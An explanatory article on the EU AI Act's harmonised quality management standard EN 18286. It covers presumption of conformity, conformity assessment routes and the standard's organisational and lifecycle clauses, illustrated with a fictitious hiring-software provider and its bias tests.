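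The legislators touched on the issue in July 2026 without resolving it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) adds a subparagraph to Article 40(2) that requires the Commission to request further standards or similar documents to facilitate "joint compliance and presumption of conformity" with Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter III and with the product laws in Annex I. Osborne Clarke called it unclear whether the new wording replaced the whole of Article 40(2), but the official text states that the subparagraph "is added". The older wording therefore remains. It obliges the Commission to request standards for all of Section 2 and does not mention Section 3.

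The new subparagraph is a good argument for a presumption under Article 17, because legislators would be unlikely to order standards that facilitate a presumption for Section 3 if no such presumption could exist. Recital 21 of the regulation similarly refers to cited standards that give a presumption of conformity with the Act's "requirements or obligations". The original Act also hints at one in Article 17, where the rule for financial institutions requires them to take into account the harmonised standards "referred to in Article 40", which would be odd if Article 40 had nothing to do with quality management. The Commission also asked for a standard on Article 17 and then cited it.

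The argument against starts with the legislators' decision to amend Article 40 without changing its first paragraph. The new subparagraph requires the Commission to request documents and gives providers no rights. In Annex ZA, CEN and CENELEC state that complying with the listed clauses confers a presumption once the Commission has cited the standard, but an annex by two private associations cannot extend a regulation. The draft is also inconsistent on this point, since its definitions place the Act's essential requirements in Section 2, while Table ZA.1 lists Article 17 under the heading "Essential Requirements".

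Authorities will probably apply the presumption to Article 17. This is an inference from the texts and the Commission's conduct. An authority that refused would have to reject the interpretation the Commission relied on when it requested and cited the standard. Courts are less predictable, because a court could apply the literal wording of Article 40(1). No provider can have tested the point in a dispute yet, because the duty does not apply before December 2027.

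If a court rejected the presumption, the provider would still have a good case. It could present its conformity with EN 18286 as evidence that its quality system is adequate, and few authorities would dismiss a standard that the Commission had reviewed against the Act. But the provider would again bear the burden of proof. The legislators could remove the doubt by amending Article 40(1) to refer to Section 3.

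### Self-assessment and outside assessment

Before a high-risk AI system goes on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment under Article 43. The Act has two procedures for Annex III systems. In one, called internal control, the provider itself verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, checks the technical documentation against the essential requirements, and confirms that the design process and post-market monitoring match the documentation.

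In the other procedure, set out in Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can ask for more evidence, run its own tests and get access to the training data. If all other means have failed, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters. If the AI system passes, the body issues a certificate. It then audits the provider periodically, and the provider must report any planned change to the quality management system.

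#### A provider of hiring software

Article 43(2) prescribes internal control for seven areas of Annex III, including employment. The provider of a program that ranks job applicants therefore assesses its own conformity whether or not it follows a standard, so the citation of EN 18286 does not change the procedure.

EN 18286 does make it easier for the company to verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17, because the company can check its procedures against the standard's clauses instead of interpreting the article alone. If an authority later disagrees, the company can rely on the presumption of conformity, subject to the doubt about Section 3. The standard helps very little with the next step, examining the program against the essential requirements.

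Under Article 43(6), the Commission can require full or partial outside assessment for these seven areas, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. If it does, a hiring-software provider that already follows EN 18286 would be better prepared for an audit.

#### A provider of biometric systems

Applying standards can give the provider of a biometric system, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd, a choice of assessment procedure. Under Article 43(1), the provider may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards or, where applicable, common specifications, the Commission's substitute for missing standards. It must use a notified body if neither exists or if it has applied a standard only in part. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, a notified body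 must assess the restricted part.

EN 18286 alone does not give the company this choice. Article 43(1) concerns standards that a provider uses to demonstrate compliance with Section 2, and the draft of EN 18286 covers only one sentence of that section. A provider might argue that it qualifies because it has applied all of a harmonised standard, but this argument is weak. It would let a company avoid outside assessment of its data, accuracy and human oversight by following a standard that gives no presumption of conformity on those subjects. This too is an inference, since Article 43(1) does not explicitly say that the standards must cover every requirement.

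If the Commission cites only EN 18286, the company would therefore need a notified body. The standard would still help with half of the assessment, the half in which the body must decide whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17. If the Commission also cites standards for the rest of Section 2 before December 2027 and the company applies them in full, it can choose internal control instead.

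A public body, rather than an independent testing company, assesses some systems. If law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. Recital 35 of the Omnibus gives the task to the Commission when a system needs outside assessment and the Commission's AI Office supervises it. The AI Office supervises certain systems whose provider, or another member of the provider's group, also developed the general-purpose model behind them.

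#### AI in regulated products

AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that product law requires, and that assessment includes the AI Act's essential requirements. The Omnibus added an explicit assessment of the quality management system under Article 17. EN 18286 may therefore be more useful for products that involve a notified body than for hiring software, because the notified body will examine the organisation before the product goes on sale. A manufacturer does not need to run two quality systems. CEN-CENELEC's draft gives the example of medical device makers, who commonly follow the quality standard ISO 13485 and can add the AI requirements to their existing processes.

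Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment if it applies harmonised standards. The Omnibus confirms that the manufacturer keeps this option when its product contains a high-risk AI system. But it must also have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements of Section 2, so applying EN 18286 is not enough.

### The legal status of a harmonised standard

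The leading judgment on the legal status of harmonised standards arose from damage to a youth centre in Dublin. Irish Asphalt had supplied rock aggregate for the building, and the builder, James Elliott Construction, blamed it for "pyrite heave", swelling caused by a mineral in the rock. The repairs cost €1.55 million, according to the law firm William Fry's note *Court of Justice of the European Union ruling on pyrite case*. The builder claimed that the aggregate breached terms that Irish law implies into sales contracts, which require goods to be of merchantable quality and fit for their purpose.

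CEN had written a harmonised standard for such aggregates, EN 13242:2002, at the Commission's request. Under the EU's construction products directive, products that conformed to the standard were presumed fit for use. The Irish Supreme Court considered that the builder should win under national law, but it first asked the EU Court of Justice how the standard affected the case. It asked, among other things, whether a supplier needed to prove CE marking to rely on the presumption in the standard's Annex ZA.

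The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* on 27 October 2016. According to the legal site EU Law Radar, the standard in that case forms part of EU law for the purpose of preliminary rulings, in which the Court answers questions from national courts, so the Court can interpret it. But national law alone decides whether such a standard supplies an implied term of a private contract.

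Under the judgment, a national court unsure what a clause of EN 18286 means could ask the Court of Justice to interpret it, so CEN and CENELEC would not have final authority over the meaning of their own text. The standard is still voluntary. The Court quotes the recitals of the construction directive, which described harmonised standards as texts by private bodies that "must remain non-mandatory".

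Lawyers disagree about how far the words "part of EU law" extend. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) argues that they concern only the Court's jurisdiction to give preliminary rulings. The legal scholar Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, sees the judgment as opening the way for European courts to become more closely involved in technical standardisation. The two views are compatible on interpretation. Their differences matter more for other questions, such as whether a court could review a clause of EN 18286 for errors, or whether the public has a right to read the standard.

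### Certificates, CE marking and liability

The presumption of conformity depends on whether a company conforms to EN 18286, and it does not come with a certificate. A private auditor's confirmation that the company follows the standard may be useful evidence. Under the AI Act, a notified body issues certificates after an assessment under Annex VII, and they are valid for up to four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in regulated products.

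Following the standard also does not entitle a provider to use the CE marking, which shows that the AI system meets the essential requirements and any other EU product law that requires the marking. Before affixing it, the provider must complete the conformity assessment and sign an EU declaration of conformity. The declaration lists the harmonised standards the provider has used, which can include EN 18286, but by signing it the provider takes responsibility for meeting all the requirements in Section 2. If the system processes personal data, the provider must also declare that it complies with EU data protection law.

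Other laws continue to apply in full. Article 2 of the AI Act preserves the EU's rules on data protection, consumer protection and product safety, and lets member states give workers stronger protection when employers use AI. A rejected applicant who sues for discrimination does not have to overcome a presumption under the AI Act. The same probably holds for contracts. If a supermarket chain sues its supplier because the hiring software does not work as promised, the national court will decide under its own contract law, as in the Irish case.

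The presumption also does not excuse a provider from acting on a known problem. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to believe that its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A company that discovers its ranking program unlawfully disadvantages older applicants must act even if all its procedures follow EN 18286.

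## What does the standard require of a company's organisation?

Clauses 4 to 7 and 10 of EN 18286 cover a provider's compliance strategy, records, management, staff and reviews. Clauses 8 and 9 cover the work on each AI system. Unless otherwise stated, the wording and clause numbers here come from the public enquiry draft that CEN-CENELEC released in October 2025. The published edition covers the same subjects in nearly the same order, judging by BSI's *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026*, but individual requirements may have changed after the enquiry.

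The verb in a clause determines how far the clause binds a provider. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. A provider must meet a "shall" to conform to the clause, but it can depart from a "should". Notes and informative annexes add no requirements. A document that contains only guidance and recommendations cannot give a legal presumption of conformity, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service.

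### What "quality" means

ISO 9001, the general quality management standard used in all industries, ties quality partly to what customers expect. EN 18286 leaves customer expectations out and defines quality as a set of characteristics "that fulfils regulatory requirements", which include at least those of the AI Act. The webinar slides *EN 18286*, by three BSI employees (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), still included this definition in July 2026.

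Under EN 18286, the quality of an AI system depends on whether it complies with the law. A program that unlawfully ranks older job applicants lower has poor quality, even if it halves the time spent on each vacancy and the employer is delighted with it. A lawful program can have excellent quality even if it is slow and has an ugly interface.

Other definitions follow the same logic. A "complaint" is a statement that an AI system breaches regulatory requirements or has caused or is causing harm, so a customer who reports only that the software is slow has not made a complaint in this sense. A "requirement" is a need or expectation that is "stated and obligatory". The standard omits the words "generally implied" from the ISO definition, so customers' unspoken expectations are not requirements. The interests of job applicants count even though they did not buy the software, because quality includes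 the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights that the law requires.

The definition makes the standard less useful for AI systems that are not high-risk, because the Act requires little of their providers. Naderi and colleagues reviewed the clauses as they would apply to such a provider. They judged that an auditor could fully assess about 47% of them, and another 37% with some reinterpretation. The remaining 16%, which include most of the compliance strategy, have no content left for these providers. They concluded that these providers can use EN 18286 as a management tool but not to show regulatory conformity.

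### The compliance strategy

Clause 4.2 requires the provider to determine which regulatory requirements its AI systems must meet and to review them systematically. For hiring software, these include the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act and the duties on monitoring and incident reporting. They may also include requirements from other laws, such as data protection law.

The provider must then set the scope of its quality management system under Clause 4.3, deciding which AI systems it covers and where its boundaries lie. The provider must take into account the legal requirements and each AI system's intended purpose. A company that sells both payroll and hiring software can limit the quality management system to the hiring software and the division that makes it. "Top management" then means the people who run that division, so in a large group the duties of top management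 may not apply to the board.

Clause 4.4 requires a written strategy that covers at least the quality management system itself, the essential requirements, post-market monitoring, serious incidents and data management. For each essential requirement that applies, the provider must choose one or more of four ways to comply. The choice determines how much the provider has to write down.

| Way to comply | What the provider has to document |
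|---|---|
| A harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal | Which essential requirements it meets in this way |
| Common specifications adopted by the Commission | Which essential requirements it meets in this way |
| Another standard | Which essential requirements lack full coverage by cited standards or common specifications, what measures it uses instead, why they are suitable, and objective evidence that they meet every requirement |
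| Another technical specification or its own solution | The same as for another standard |

The heavier duty also applies if a cited standard has restrictions and does not fully cover a requirement. The provider must put the justification and evidence in the technical documentation, where an authority or notified body will look for them.

The draft illustrates an own solution with a company that makes AI-enabled fall detectors and bases its technical approach on an in-depth risk assessment of that use. The provider of hiring software could do the same for accuracy. It would record that no cited standard covers accuracy, describe its test, explain why the errors it measures are the ones that matter to applicants and employers, and attach the results. A statement that its engineers consider the program accurate would not be enough.

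As long as EN 18286 is the only cited standard, a provider has to plan for the heavier documentation for nearly all the essential requirements. Clause 4.4 specifies the kind of evidence a provider must produce but not how much is enough, so two providers could both follow it and arrive at very different levels of proof.

### Documents written for auditors

Clause 4.5 requires the provider to document its quality management system, showing in detail how it ensures compliance. The provider must write the documentation for auditors and keep it available to notified bodies and authorities. It must be clear, version-controlled and in an official EU language. It includes the scope, the quality policy and objectives, the procedures, how the processes interact, and written evidence that the provider follows the standard.

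The documentation of the quality system must be shared by all the AI systems in scope. Evidence about a particular system, such as its test results, belongs in that system's technical documentation. A company with five high-risk products therefore needs one description of its quality system and five sets of technical documentation.

The provider must also control its documents. Whoever approved a document must approve changes to it, unless the provider designates someone else who has the relevant background information. Each document must have identifying details, such as a title, date, author or reference number. Documents about a developed and tested AI system must remain available for at least the lifetime the provider has defined for the system, and longer if the law requires it.

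### Management and named roles

Clause 5 requires top management to ensure that the company has a quality policy and quality objectives, that the necessary resources are available, that other managers can carry out their roles, and that the requirements become part of the company's ordinary processes. Top management must also ensure that the quality system achieves its intended results. A culture of responsible AI appears only in a note, as one way managers can show commitment.

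The quality policy must include commitments to meet the applicable requirements and to keep improving the quality system. It must also implement the compliance strategy, so it is more specific than the general statement of values that many companies publish.

EN 18286 requires top management to give someone the authority to ensure that the quality system conforms to the standard and to report on the system's performance. Top management must also assign responsibility for reviewing the legal requirements and following technical and regulatory developments. The company must define responsibilities and decision-making authority for every AI system in scope.

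The provider's most specific duty is to assign "a specific role" accountability for overseeing the risk management system and approving the measures that control risks. An authority that investigates a harmful system can then find out who approved those measures. But Clause 5 does not require the person in that role to be independent of the team that builds or sells the product, so a head of product with sales targets could approve the measures for their own product.

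A provider may outsource roles and responsibilities, but it must still ensure that the outsourced work complies with the quality system and the law. For example, if a software company hires a freelance lawyer to follow changes to the AI Act and the lawyer misses one, the company still has to answer to the authority. The draft recommends, but does not require, that a provider encourage its departments to work consistently with one another.

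### Planning, competence and communication

Clause 6 covers risks that could stop the quality system from working. For example, the only engineer who knows how the company selected its training data might leave. The provider must identify such risks, plan how to address them and evaluate whether its actions work. According to a note, these risks should not be confused with those of the AI system itself, which Clause 8 covers.

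The provider must also set quality objectives, which the draft defines as measurable goals for consistently meeting regulatory requirements. It must decide how to reach them and who will be responsible. For example, a hiring-software company might aim to test every new version for differences between age groups before release. A sales target would not be a quality objective because it does not concern regulatory requirements.

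Clause 7 requires the provider to supply the necessary resources, taking into account staff, knowledge, infrastructure, security of supply and time. An auditor could therefore ask whether a product team had enough time for its tests, although the draft does not define how much is enough.

EN 18286 requires staff whose work affects the quality objectives to be competent through education, training or experience, and the provider must keep evidence of this. The provider must also have, or have access to, people who understand the legal requirements and the purpose of its AI systems. A note explains that the legal requirements include those on health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider could hardly understand the Act's requirements without knowing something about fundamental rights, although the note itself creates no separate duty. The provider can get this knowledge from outside, for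 instance from a specialist in discrimination law.

When deciding what competence it needs, the provider must consider how people could foreseeably misuse the system, how the system affects those exposed to it, and whether people with disabilities can use it. EN 18286 refers to a Canadian standard for guidance on accessibility.

These duties are stricter than the Act's general rule on staff knowledge of AI, which the European Union relaxed in July 2026. Providers and deployers now only have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff, whereas before they had to ensure a sufficient level of it.

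The provider must have procedures for communicating with authorities and answering their reasoned requests in time. If an AI system or the quality system fails to meet a requirement, the provider must inform the relevant parties and tell them what it has done about it. The standard lists these parties as market surveillance authorities, notified bodies, importers, distributors, authorised representatives and deployers, but not the people the system affects. A job applicant rejected by a faulty program might therefore learn of the fault only from the employer or an authority.

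### Reviews and staff concerns

Clause 10 requires the provider to review the effectiveness of its quality system at planned intervals, using clear and measurable criteria. The provider chooses both the interval and the criteria. It must carry out an extra review when an investigation of a serious incident finds the quality system inadequate, and it must record the results of its reviews.

The draft recommends, but does not require, that a review draw on complaints, feedback, reports to authorities, the performance of AI systems in operation and audit results. It has no clause requiring internal audits, although ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, both require them. A company that already audits itself under one of those standards has good reason to continue.

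Under the standard, a provider "can" set up a process for staff to report concerns about its role in an AI system, but does not have to. If it does, the process should allow confidential or anonymous reports, be open to contractors as well as employees, have qualified people with powers to investigate, and protect those involved from reprisals. The drafters adapted this from the guidance in ISO/IEC 42001. Many companies must have an internal reporting channel anyway, because EU whistleblower law generally requires one for private employers with at least 50 workers.

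Under Clause 4.1 of the draft, the provider "shall" continually improve its quality system, but under Clause 10.3 it only "should". The drafters may have resolved this inconsistency later by removing the duty. The draft's scope statement includes "improvement", whereas the final scope in the iTeh Standards catalogue lists only definition, implementation and maintenance. The later clause list that Naderi and colleagues used also ends at 10.2. However, BSI still describes the published edition as covering improvement. Article 17 does not explicitly require continual improvement, so removing the duty would bring the standard closer to the law.

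Annex ZA of the draft omits the quality policy, Clause 6, the competence clause and Clause 10, but a provider may still need to address them to have the presumption of conformity. The annex lists Clause 4.5, which requires the quality system's documentation to include the policy, the objectives, evidence for Clause 7 and references to the procedures in Clause 10.

### Why ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001 were not enough

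ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is for organisations that provide or use AI products and services, according to iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*. A supermarket chain can therefore be certified for how it uses hiring software, even if it develops none.

The Joint Research Centre explained that ISO/IEC 42001 does not fit the Act because existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects individuals from the AI system. A company that looks only at its own objectives might accept a risk of discrimination because it expects few lawsuits. The Act requires it to consider the harm to the people affected. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess how their AI systems affect individuals and society, but it leaves them more freedom than the Act does to decide what to do about the results.

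The Joint Research Centre also wanted a standard that focused on products, covered their whole life and addressed every part of Article 17. It accepted that new standards could reuse suitable clauses of ISO/IEC 42001. According to notes in the draft, the drafters adapted that standard's clauses on the duties of top management, the quality policy and the quality objectives.

The Joint Research Centre also demanded clear, precise and verifiable requirements, which the organisational clauses only partly provide. An auditor can easily check whether a specific role is responsible for risk management, but the terms "relevant expertise" and "planned intervals" leave much to judgement.

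### What a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse

CEN-CENELEC's draft has two annexes that match its clauses with those of ISO 9001:2015 and ISO/IEC 42001:2023. The last column below draws on the draft itself and on Naderi and colleagues' list of additions.

| Draft of EN 18286 | ISO 9001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | What a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 to 4.3: quality system, legal requirements, scope | 4 | 4 | A scope defined by AI systems, and a list of the legal requirements for each |
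| 4.4: compliance strategy | None | None | The whole strategy |
| 4.5: documented information | 7.5 | 7.5 | Documentation that authorities and notified bodies can use |
| 5: management responsibility | 5 | 5 | A policy that implements the strategy; a specific role for overseeing risk management |
| 6: planning | 6 | 6 | Objectives based on legal requirements |
| 7: support | 7.2 for competence, 8.2.1 for communication | 7 | Competence in the Act's requirements; procedures for dealing with authorities |
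| 8: product realisation | 8 | 8 | Requirements, tests, data procedures and technical documentation for each AI system |
| 9: operation and control | None | None | Post-market monitoring and incident reporting |
| 10: performance evaluation | 9 and 10 | 9 and 10 | A review when a serious incident exposes a weakness in the quality system |

The annexes match clauses by heading rather than content. For example, they pair the draft's communication clause with an ISO 9001 clause about customers, though the draft's clause mostly covers authorities and other parties in the supply chain. The annexes also understate the overlap in places. They show no counterpart for Clause 9, yet according to a note in the draft, the clause on documenting nonconformities is identical to text in ISO/IEC 42001.

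Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap with ISO/IEC 42001 as high for the management clauses and expect a company with a mature system to integrate them easily. They find the largest gaps in the controls for individual products. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company select its controls on data management, whereas EN 18286 requires every provider to have data procedures.

Their estimate is plausible because the drafters borrowed so much of the text, but BSI sells certification and training for these standards. One slide also states that any provider or deployer of a high-risk AI system will have to undergo an outside conformity assessment. This is wrong, since the Act prescribes self-assessment for hiring software, and the mistake favours BSI's business.

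A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 would therefore do best to keep its document control, training records, internal audits and management reviews. It would do best to start the new work with an inventory of its AI systems. Naderi and colleagues recommend one that lists each system's risk class and intended purpose. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

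### Medical devices and banks

EN 18286 is closer to ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices, than to ISO 9001. EN 18286 and ISO 13485 are both standards for "regulatory purposes", and the draft of EN 18286 shares the headings "Management responsibility" and "Product realization" with ISO 13485. But the draft has no annex that matches its clauses with those of ISO 13485, so device makers have to do the matching themselves.

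Companies that already run a quality system can build the AI Act's requirements into it. A company that makes tumour-detection software, for example, will already control its documents, check its suppliers and handle complaints. It would probably have to add procedures for training data and extend its risk management to fundamental rights. If the software misses tumours more often in one ethnic group than in others, the company would have to consider discrimination as well as patient safety.

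Under Article 17(4), banks that follow the internal governance rules of financial services law must separately fulfil only three parts of the quality management duty: risk management, post-market monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents. A bank that develops its own credit-scoring system could therefore concentrate on the parts of EN 18286 that cover these subjects. It cannot ignore the rest, because Article 17(4) also requires it to take harmonised standards into account.

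### Small firms and costs

The draft applies to providers of any size and has no shorter set of clauses for small ones. Its introduction says a provider can take its size into account as long as it keeps the rigour and protection that the law requires. The clauses let a small firm use outside experts and outsource roles, and in a one-person business that person is top management. The draft also recommends matching the effort spent on periodic reviews to the risks of the AI systems.

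The main relief is in Article 63 of the Act, which now lets every small or medium-sized enterprise comply with certain elements of the quality management system in a simplified way. These firms have fewer than 250 staff and either an annual turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. They must still meet the essential requirements, carry out post-market monitoring and report incidents.

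Commission guidelines determine what a small firm may simplify. A Commission document on IPEX, the information exchange of the EU's parliaments, announces guidelines for small and medium-sized enterprises and for small mid-caps, which are larger companies with fewer than 750 staff. But the EU's recital on Article 63 mentions only small and medium-sized enterprises. A company with 400 staff therefore cannot be sure of qualifying for the simplified route, although the general rule that the quality system should be proportionate to a company's size still applies. It also benefits from the simplified documentation duties that the amendment gives to both groups, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

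The Act also sets a lower maximum fine for smaller firms. A large company that fails to run a quality management system can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is whichever is lower, so a firm with a turnover of €5 million would pay at most €150,000.

The German standards body DIN (2026) lists the German edition of the standard, dated September 2026, from €149.80. The larger expense is likely to be the staff time needed to write the procedures, train people and keep the evidence up to date. Firms without an existing quality system will need the most time.

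## What does the standard require over the life of an AI system?

Clauses 8 and 9 of EN 18286 apply to each AI system individually, from the first decision about its purpose until the last customer stops using it. Suppose a small firm develops software that ranks job applicants, a high-risk use under Annex III of the AI Act, and sells it to a supermarket chain that is hiring shop staff. The example and its figures and dates are fictitious.

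The wording and clause numbers below come from CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft. Clauses 8 and 9 end at 8.7 and 9.6 in that draft, but at 8.9 and 9.7 in the clause list that Naderi and colleagues used in July 2026, so the numbers in the published edition probably differ.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The firm first has to determine the software's intended purpose. The Act's definition, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, covers the use the provider intends and the conditions of that use, and it refers to sales material as well as the instructions for use and technical documentation. A marketing department can therefore widen the purpose by accident. If the instructions limit the software to filling shop-floor jobs but a brochure advertises it as a way to find "your next store manager", the firm will have trouble arguing that it never intended the software for management posts.

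The firm must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that can result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A busy recruiter might interview the top ten applicants and reject the rest unread, although the instructions say to look at every application. A shop manager might use the program on existing staff to decide whom to dismiss. Applicants might have a chatbot write their applications in wording that the program scores highly. The firm has to allow for such misuse when it writes its requirements and plans its tests, but it does not have to make all of it impossible.

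### Turning the law into testable requirements

Clause 8.3 requires the firm to translate the law into explicit features that engineers can use in design and development. These "AI system requirements" must cover the subjects of Articles 10 and 12 to 15, from data to cybersecurity, and the risk management measures the firm has chosen.

Each requirement has to be unambiguous, and someone must be able to verify or validate it. "The ranking shall be fair" would fail on both counts, because two engineers could read it differently and neither could test it. The firm might write the following instead:

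| Subject in the Act | The firm's own requirement |
|---|---|
| Data and bias (Article 10) | In tests, the shortlisting rate for women is at least 0.8 times the rate for men |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | The program logs its version, the time and the vacancy for every ranking |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | The program sends no rejection until a recruiter has opened the application and confirmed the decision |
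| Accuracy (Article 15) | The program shortlists at least 70% of the test applicants whom experienced recruiters consider suitable |
| Robustness (Article 15) | Reordering the sections of a CV moves no applicant by more than three places |

The set as a whole must be complete and free of contradictions. For example, a rule to delete all applicant data when a vacancy closes would conflict with a rule that recruiters must be able to reconstruct a ranking six months later.

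Before the software goes on sale, the firm must review the requirements to confirm that they cover the applicable law and that it can meet them, and record the result. The firm then writes more detailed specifications, such as which parts of an application the program may use, and keeps them in the technical documentation.

### Verification, validation and limits for passing

Verification confirms, with objective evidence, that the program meets its specifications, and validation confirms that those specifications are adequate for the intended purpose. Suppose the firm tests the program on neatly formatted CVs from office workers and finds that it reads their work history correctly, as specified. The program would pass verification but fail validation, because most applicants for supermarket jobs fill in a short form on their phones and send no CV.

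Machine learning engineers instead use "validation data" to mean data for tuning a model and evaluating it during development. According to a note in the draft, the two meanings are not directly related.

The firm must finish validating the software before selling it. It must also validate later modifications before release, even those too small to need a new conformity assessment.

Test plans must include methods and "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. Since the limits are part of the plan, the firm must set them before it runs the test.

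Suppose it has set the limit of 0.8 in the table and runs the program on 400 test applications. The program shortlists 40 of the 200 women, or 20%, and 60 of the 200 men, or 30%. The ratio of the two rates is 20 divided by 30, or 0.67, so the program fails. It would have had to shortlist at least 48 women to pass with the same result for men.

The firm chose the limit of 0.8 itself. Neither EN 18286 nor the AI Act prescribes such a limit. The figure resembles the "four-fifths rule", which US authorities use as a rule of thumb for detecting discrimination in hiring, but it has no special status in EU law.

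The firm also chose the measure, and the program could have passed under a different one. Suppose experienced recruiters had judged 50 of the women and 75 of the men suitable, and the program had shortlisted 36 of those women and 54 of those men. It would then have shortlisted 72% of the suitable applicants in each group, a ratio of 1.0. But this measure relies on the recruiters' judgements being correct, so it would not detect the problem if they had underrated women.

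Chance has a larger effect on the ratio when the test is small. With only 200 people in each group, a 95% confidence interval around 0.67 runs from about 0.47 to 0.94, so the true ratio could be above the firm's limit of 0.8. If the firm found the same rates among 2,000 women and 2,000 men, the interval would narrow to between 0.60 and 0.74, below the limit. The draft requires tests to be reproducible and in line with best practice, but it sets no minimum number of test cases.

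After the failed test, the firm looks for the cause and finds that the program deducts points for gaps in employment, which are more common among women because more of them take time off to care for children. It removes the deduction and repeats the test with 4,000 new applications. This time the program shortlists 520 of 2,000 women and 600 of 2,000 men, a ratio of 0.87, so it passes. The firm has to keep written evidence of the results and of what it did about them. If it had lowered the limit to 0.65 instead, an auditor should be able to see the change in its version-controlled documents.

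### Consulting the people affected

Annex A of the draft describes how a provider can consult the groups its system could harm about their fundamental rights. The provider sets aside staff and money, identifies those groups, decides what it wants to learn, and chooses a method they can take part in. It then documents the findings and tells the participants what resulted from them. The annex recommends starting at inception, before design begins. Someone who had returned to work after raising children, for example, might have warned the firm about employment gaps before it wrote any code. If direct consultation is impossible, the provider can turn to independent experts, such as human rights organisations.

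All of this is advice, because Annex A is informative and the clauses that refer to it say only that the provider "should consider" consultation. An example in the validation clause uses stronger language for systems that recruit or manage workers, as this firm's does. It calls consulting workers and their representatives "essential" for knowing which impacts to investigate. But an example cannot create a duty. The binding text requires the firm only to consider, where applicable, whether affected people need to be involved in its processes, so it could conform to the draft without speaking to any job applicants.

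A short part of the annex also advises providers to measure a system's effects on people only after informing those people of any material risks and obtaining their express consent. In recruitment, that consent may not be freely given, because applicants may not feel able to refuse an employer they want to work for. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) lists both the consultation and the estimation of impacts in the published edition's contents.

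The draft also recommends, but does not require, that a provider set up processes to identify and reduce the system's environmental impacts throughout its life and give deployers information about them. For example, the firm could measure how much electricity the program uses per thousand applications. BSI's description of the published edition still mentions environmental sustainability, but parts of that description may follow the draft.

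### Data

Clause 8.5 requires procedures for everything the firm does with data to prepare an AI system for sale, including acquisition, labelling, filtering, storage and retention. The firm must also define how it decides what data it needs and how it prepares that data. The effort should be proportionate to the system's risk.

Suppose the firm trains the program on 50,000 old applications, each labelled "hired" or "not hired". The firm's procedures should require someone to record where the applications came from, who assigned the labels and which records were left out. That person may then notice that the labels show whom managers chose rather than who did the job well. The draft does not specify how representative the data must be or how much bias is too much. CEN and CENELEC are leaving that to separate standards on datasets and bias.

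The firm also needs a plan for the end of the system's life that specifies how it will destroy or archive data it no longer uses. It may not destroy any data it still needs to prove compliance.

### Suppliers and bought-in models

Few firms of this size train their own language model. Suppose this one pays a large AI company for access to a general-purpose model that summarises each application, and the firm's own software then ranks the summaries. The firm is still the provider of the whole system and is responsible for what the model does inside it.

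The draft has no separate rules for general-purpose models. Clause 9.2 covers them together with all other components, data and services from outside the firm, including data labelling and testing. The firm must set criteria for choosing suppliers, such as reliability and the likely effect of their product on the system, and then monitor and re-evaluate the suppliers it chooses. It must also document that whatever it buys remains "within the control of its quality management system".

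That last demand is hard to meet when the model runs on another company's servers. The firm cannot inspect the training data or stop the supplier from developing the model further, but it can control how it uses the model. It can ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes, and run its 4,000 test applications through every new version before switching. The draft requires the firm to decide on such checks and keep records of them.

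The draft also recommends that a provider tell suppliers what it expects of them, for instance on known security flaws and their own quality systems. This may be only a recommendation because a small firm has little influence over a large AI company. Article 25 of the Act gives providers some help by requiring a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models, although many open-source models are exempt.

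### Version tracing

Clause 9.1 requires the firm to identify each version of its software and link it to the matching instructions for use, technical documentation and test evidence. The firm must also be able to trace each version to every company it supplied with that version. If version 3.2 turns out to be faulty, the firm can find the customers who have it.

The draft only recommends linking each version of the system to the datasets and AI models inside it, but this is worth doing for this firm. If the rankings change while the firm's own code stays the same, the bought-in model is the likely cause, but the firm would struggle to prove it without a record of which model version was running at the time.

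### Substantial modification

A provider must carry out a new conformity assessment when it substantially modifies a high-risk system. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change after the system is on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the essential requirements or alters the intended purpose. The draft standard's definition is broader because it replaces "essential requirements" with all applicable regulatory requirements, but the Act's wording determines when the legal duty arises.

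The firm probably does not need a new assessment if it redesigns a menu, but it does if it starts selling the program for choosing which employees to promote, because that changes the intended purpose. An unplanned switch to a different language model is also likely to require one, since it can affect accuracy and bias. The Act does not specify whether a change that only improves compliance "affects" it, so providers will have to judge some cases themselves. For hiring software, the firm would repeat its self-assessment. Providers whose systems need a notified body face more expense and delay.

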